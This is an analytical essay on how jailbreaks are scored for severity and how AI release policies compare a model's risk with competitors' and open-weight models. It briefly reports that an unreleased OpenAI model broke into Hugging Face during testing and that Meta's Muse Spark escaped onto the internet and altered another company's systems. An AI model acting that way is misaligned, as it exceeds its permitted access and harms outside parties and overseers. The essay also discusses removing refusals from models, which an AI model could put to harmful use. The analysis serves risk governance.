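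In early July Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic was working on it with Project Glasswing partners and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its collaborators. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
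| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential | It is already public |

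The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the vendor had no quick way to block it. In Mitchell's (2026) examples from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack would be CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless database attack found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

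Capability gain is scored first, and a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's recall would probably be rated CJS-0. That result favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale, but this doesn't make the rule wrong.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

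### When other models improve

The zero-gain rule is consistent with the opening formula only if every blocked attacker switches. With r = 1, the patch removes q(1 − s) of the harm, which is zero only when s = 1. If half of the attackers would give up instead of setting up Kimi K2.7, blocking a CJS-0 jailbreak still prevents about half of the harm it was causing. The scale measures whether an equivalent tool exists, but people often don't use the tools available to them. For example, forum users complained that offline models were slow and demanding.

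A jailbreak's severity score also falls whenever another vendor releases a capable model, even though the world may have become more dangerous. Suppose a jailbreak of a hosted model would enable 100 units of harm, the best open-weight substitute is poor (r = 0.1), and half of the blocked attackers switch to it. A patch with q = 0.99 leaves about 6 units. If somebody then publishes an open-weight model as good as the hosted one, r rises to 1 and about 50 units remain. The jailbreak would now score zero if reassessed, although the remaining harm would have grown about eightfold.

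The lower score still helps a vendor decide which jailbreak to fix first, since a patch now achieves less, but it would mislead a government that read it as a measure of danger. CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, and one of them, "unlocks", also ranks already available capabilities low. But CNAS has no rule that stops the assessment there, so officials would still consider how widely the technique had spread and whether it worked on long tasks carried out by agents.

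An open-weight model's improvement can justify lowering a jailbreak's score only if it shows up in a test on the harmful task itself. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks in July. But K3 never produced a complete exploit when the British and American institutes tested it, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 could still have given attackers more than those benchmarks suggest. The right comparison also depends on what hardware the attacker has.

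If one prompt unlocks a dangerous ability in two hosted models, and nothing else has that ability, counting a competitor's jailbroken model as an existing tool would let each vendor cite the other's model and score the jailbreak at zero. Yet patching both models would make the ability unavailable. Assessors could avoid this problem by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working and what open-weight models can do with their refusals removed.

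The rival scale in 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats transfer in the opposite way, rating a jailbreak as more severe when it affects more models and vendors, which 0din calls its blast radius. This helps identify jailbreaks that several companies need to hear about quickly. It could also give a high score to a prompt that makes ten models repeat textbook information, unless the other parts of the assessment corrected for that. A vendor deciding whether to patch alone or warn its competitors would want to know both Anthropic's capability gain and 0din's blast radius.

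The changing comparison with other models affects what Fable 5 blocks as well as how Anthropic scores jailbreaks. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 class searching for flaws as high-risk if other widely available models can't find them, and as low-risk if they can. Anthropic reasons that once many models can find a flaw, defenders gain more than attackers from letting Fable 5 find and fix it. As competitors improve, Fable 5 should mostly allow some of the same requests it should refuse today, even if Fable 5 itself doesn't change.

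## How release policies use comparisons with models already available

Many decisions about whether to release a model and how strongly to protect it depend on what other models can do, and Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks does too. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline. If the baseline includes open-weight models that nobody can patch, a new model with weak safeguards may seem to add very little risk.

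The best-known statement of the idea is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They argued that showing an open-weight model can help with a crime doesn't establish that it adds risk, because a search engine or a hosted model might help just as much. Under their approach, an analyst should first identify the threat and describe the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst should then look for evidence of the risk that open models add (the marginal risk), assess how easily people could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

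The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, weighing their risks and benefits against those of hosted models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, but didn't rule out later restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

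### Baselines with and without AI

A claim about marginal risk is only meaningful if the baseline is clear. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes two main options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

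The choice of baseline can decide whether a company releases a model. Suppose a group planning an attack has a 2% chance of success without AI, 5% with the best model it can already get, and 5.5% with a new one. The new model adds 3.5 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and half a point against the post-AI baseline. A company that allows an increase of at most one point would hold the model back if it used the pre-AI baseline but release it if it used the post-AI baseline.

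OpenAI uses both kinds of comparison. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, places a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed and predates ChatGPT, so a competitor's release can't change the model's tier. However, under the marginal risk section of OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a competitor's release can affect how strong OpenAI's safeguards need to be.

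Other industries also compare new products with existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), cites GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), a French principle prominent in European transport regulation. Under GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which keeps standards level or raises them. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut back on safety because a competitor has killed more passengers.

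A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model joins the others already in use. A new model can add to the total risk even if it is no more dangerous than any of its rivals, because more people use it or because attackers can combine it with another model.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for their most capable models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

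| Company | What the policy said in October 2025 | Limits or ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures | It would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones | It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
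| Google DeepMind | It might adjust the security around a model's weights if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities | It also said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them |
| Meta | A model counted as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | It was unclear how Meta would apply this test |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | It implied a comparison with competitors but gave no rule for lowering safeguards |
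| Amazon | It considered what a model adds to public research and existing tools | "Existing tools" might or might not include other AI models |

These policies change often. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic added the much broader clause in October 2024. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind removed a sentence that made its own adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta has since issued a differently named document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which is already in its second version. The 2025 wording may therefore no longer describe what these companies would do.

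OpenAI's clause probably still applied in late November 2026, although the company had announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite was prompted by OpenAI's finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and by an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face during testing. But OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra on September 1, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, includes a Preparedness assessment. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement.

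Anthropic and OpenAI both defended their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little once someone else has released an equally dangerous model without them. To rely on this argument, a company has to establish that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds, and it knows much less about its competitors' models.

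Much of this difficulty disappears if the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it, test it and remove its refusals. The main remaining uncertainty is the total risk, which depends on what attackers would do.

Williams and colleagues say the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model and can easily switch to it. They rate both conditions as questionable, and note that moving from a hosted to an open-weight model can be relatively costly. In the opening formula, these conditions mean that s, the share of blocked attackers who switch, is close to 1. Suppose an open-weight model is just as good (r = 1) and a hosted model's safeguards hold 99% of the time (q = 0.99). If half of the blocked attackers switch, about 51 of every 100 units of harm still occur, and removing the safeguards would raise that to 100. Even at s = 0.95,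 removing them would raise harm by about 5%. An equally capable, unprotected competitor therefore isn't enough to justify dropping safeguards unless nearly all blocked attackers would switch to it.

A third condition is that attackers gain nothing from using two poorly protected models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold. An attacker might use one model to find a software flaw and a second, better at programming, to exploit it. The opening formula assumes that people use one model or the other, so it understates what an attacker gains when the vendor of a hosted model relaxes its safeguards, even if a good open-weight model is already available.

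The argument for relaxing safeguards is even weaker for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company lets its chatbot do the same, the second company exposes its own users to the danger. Few of those users would otherwise have sought bad advice from the first company's chatbot.

### How small increases add up

Suppose each new release raises the risk by 5%, and every developer measures that increase from the level just before its own release. After n releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its original level. Five releases raise it by about 28%, ten by 63% and twenty by 165%, yet every developer can truthfully report an increase of only 5%. If they had all limited the risk to 5% above its original level, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

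Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and contrast it with a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless developer gives all the others a reason to relax their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit the damage from such a race. Two companies that followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. But a single company without the rule could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards until they were just stronger than its own.

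Marginal risk can also understate a developer's responsibility. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the concept as another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. One reader objected that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% if all three go ahead and 96% if only two do. The third developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total, even though its own project is 80% likely to cause a disaster.

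Courts have faced this kind of reasoning before. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines run by different companies, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some legal systems would still hold all of them liable.

A strict pre-AI baseline, which ignores existing models, could also block many releases that add little risk. Suppose ten releases have already raised risk by 63%, and a developer wants to publish an eleventh model no more capable than the tenth, which anyone can still download. Measured against the world before the first release, the eleventh looks unacceptable. Yet refusing it would hardly make anyone safer, and people would lose whatever it does better, such as working in a neglected language or running on cheaper hardware.

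A regulator could reasonably use both baselines. The post-AI baseline is suited to judging how much one more release would change the risk, while a fixed baseline is needed to judge whether the total risk has grown too large. If it has, the remedy may have to be something other than refusing the next model, such as better screening of DNA orders or stricter rules for everyone. The workshop paper recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the overall risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review from time to time whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

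A competitor clause also fits poorly with ordinary risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it assesses a product. The clause lets a company change its criteria for acceptable risk after seeing what others have released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes setting these criteria as part of the first stage of the risk management process, and says that emerging AI safety practices are often out of line with established frameworks.

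### Three open-weight releases and a pause

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared a deliberately retrained copy with its hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models. Only the comparison with open-weight models measures what the release would add for someone who wants an unprotected model, because o3 sat behind OpenAI's safeguards. The comparison with o3 helped show whether gpt-oss could be released under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which forbids deploying a model above the "High" danger threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. That would be very hard to do for weights that anyone can modify. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the threshold for biology and hacking, so a result below o3 was evidence that gpt-oss was below it too. The release therefore didn't depend on the competitor clause.

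The American company Thinking Machines relied more heavily on comparison with existing open-weight models when it released two of its own, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Company staff tested the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects, their ability to apply it, and general misuse. Four outside organisations then looked for different problems. FAR.AI, for example, tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

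Thinking Machines also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests. The retrained versions stayed comparable to existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tasks. This is the right kind of test for an open-weight release, since an attacker can do the same retraining. The company also recognised that matching existing models isn't enough by itself, and considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise.

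Thinking Machines' conclusion about Inkling rests on a post-AI baseline, which includes the AI models already available and so changes with every new model. If another developer releases something more dangerous, the same test will allow Thinking Machines to release a more dangerous version of Inkling. The company says it will have to change its approach as its models near the frontier, and that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next.

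Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through its own service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop if testers find something alarming. But once the weights are out, attackers have the same model they would have had without the stages. Fasano and colleagues later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests, so the delay seems to have been more useful than any safeguards that remained in the released weights.

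Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted models. A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only lighter measures. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind in hacking, so it isn't obvious which level of testing it would need. Under this scheme, a developer that always stays a year behind the frontier would always qualify for the lighter measures, although each of its models could do more harm than the last. The comparison with hosted models may also miss a large improvement over every model people can already download, and that improvement matters more to an attacker who needs a private copy.

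Anthropic has applied a stricter standard to its own hosted models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The decision depends on how well Anthropic's own safeguards work, even though competitors still sell very capable models. Anthropic's October 2025 policy would have allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards instead, because others had weaker ones.

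EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI has also held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. How much harm such a delay prevents depends on what other models can do. If no other model has a particular ability, the delay keeps that ability from everyone while it lasts, but if the model only matches a competitor's product, the delay mainly moves customers, and perhaps some attackers, to the competitor.

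### Official reviews and laws

Little is public about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. He attributes this partly to a campaign, led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, to prevent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He also considers the review voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten export controls against a company that refused to take part.

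If MacCarthy is right that the review excludes open-weight models, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the government's action in June, when it had Fable 5 taken offline over a jailbreak that exposed little beyond what other models could do. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether. MacCarthy points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it makes no sense for publishing the weights to exempt the new model from testing that the old one would need.

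The European Union's rules cover open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a provider of an open-weight model that poses systemic risk has to evaluate it, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The Code also allows some comparisons with other models. Commitment 6, on protecting weights from theft, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is a sound use of marginal risk, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. The same reasoning doesn't justify weakening filters against misuse, since people who could not steal a model may still use its hosted version. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether the Code permits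 comparisons with competitors for safety measures such as these filters.

An appendix to the Code lets providers do less testing of a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must itself have an acceptable level of risk, so a company can't use a competitor's dangerous release as its standard. This approach is close to the GAMAB principle.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy this law and the European Code. SB 53 mostly leaves developers to set their own thresholds, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar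 form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore use a textbook as the baseline for comparison, but not a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it has little bearing on a model that carries out an attack itself.

Tse and colleagues offer the most specific rules for open-weight releases, though they are recommendations without legal force. They sort models into three zones. A developer may fully release a green-zone model, whose risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes its refusals or retrains it to do harm. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should stage or restrict access, for example by limiting it to vetted researchers or offering the model through a hosted service while evaluating whether to publish the weights. The developer should suspend release of a red-zone model. If a model moves into the red zone after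 its weights are public, only measures elsewhere in society can help.

These policies judge a model by its modified copies, so jailbreaks barely affect the result. A model that resisted every known jailbreak could still belong in the red zone if removing its refusals made it dangerous enough.

### Three conclusions people draw from transfer

Few people say outright that attackers will make patching hosted models pointless by using the same jailbreaks on a model that nobody can patch. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made milder claims. Google DeepMind has said that some safeguards do much less good unless everyone adopts them, and OpenAI has said that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how far its own safeguards can reduce risk.

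The view that patching hosted models does little to reduce misuse is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, such as writing phishing emails. For it to hold generally, nearly every blocked attacker would have to switch to an open-weight model and lose nothing by switching. The fact that a jailbreak also works on open-weight models doesn't establish either condition.

Patching also preserves the defenders' head start, even if open-weight models eventually catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this head start a "defender's window". OpenAI benefits from this argument because it sells hosted models to defenders, but the argument doesn't depend on which company supplies them.

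Others might argue that publishing weights adds little risk because jailbreaks that work on open-weight models also work on hosted ones. Tse and colleagues make a related point, that fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models too, but they don't draw this conclusion. MacCarthy also notes that people can remove safeguards from both kinds of model, and argues that this is no reason to exempt open ones from review.

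The argument requires evidence that hosted safeguards fail easily and often. The opening formula shows how much this matters. Without any open-weight model, the remaining harm is 1 − q, and an open-weight model adds q·s·r. The table uses invented values for attackers who readily switch (s = 0.8) and lose little by doing so (r = 0.9). It sets the harm at 100 units when hosted models have no working safeguards.

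| Chance that hosted safeguards hold (q) | Harm with no open-weight model | Harm once one is available | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 97 | 7 |
| 50% | 50 | 86 | 36 |
| 99% | 1 | 72 | 71 |

The same open-weight model adds ten times as much harm in the last row as in the first. The argument was therefore much stronger when testers needed ten minutes to jailbreak a leading model than it is for the best-defended models today. It still has some force because hosted models differ greatly in robustness and an attacker can choose the least robust one that is capable enough, so the relevant value of q is the one for that model.

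Publishing weights also frees attackers from monitoring and bans, which the table leaves out.

The conclusion that patching hosted models is pointless is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that releasing an open-weight model does little harm. Patching is pointless only if open-weight models are a good substitute for hosted ones. But if they are, releasing the first such model can do a great deal of harm wherever hosted safeguards work, so both conclusions can hold only if those safeguards were already failing.

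A third conclusion is that governments should restrict open weights. MacCarthy supports a limited version. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but wants to ban particular models, open or closed, that have failed a safety assessment. Jailbreak transfer adds little to his case, since an attacker who can edit a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. He needs to show that a ban would keep a dangerous model away from enough attackers to justify its drawbacks for everyone else.

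The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because published weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which US law can reach. He adds that gun laws reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. He recognises that US law can't easily reach facilities abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to close that gap.

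His reply is more convincing for some models than for others. Rules for cloud companies could affect many users of Kimi K3, which is too large to run on most people's hardware, but fewer users of GLM-5.3, which a small company can run itself. A ban would come too late for either model.

Restricting the next model makes most sense if it would help attackers much more than those already public. With the values from the last row of the table, publishing a model with r = 0.9 adds about 8 units of harm if people can already download one with r = 0.8, about 55 if the best one available has r = 0.2, and 71 if no open-weight model exists.

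A ban on open-weight release would also harm defenders and ordinary users. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open weights that hosted services can't fully replace, including local storage of sensitive data, research that requires access to a model's internals, and security work that doesn't depend on a few suppliers. They also point out that the choice is often about how to release a model rather than whether to. For example, limiting downloads to approved users keeps some of these benefits with less risk, although one dishonest recipient could still make the weights public.
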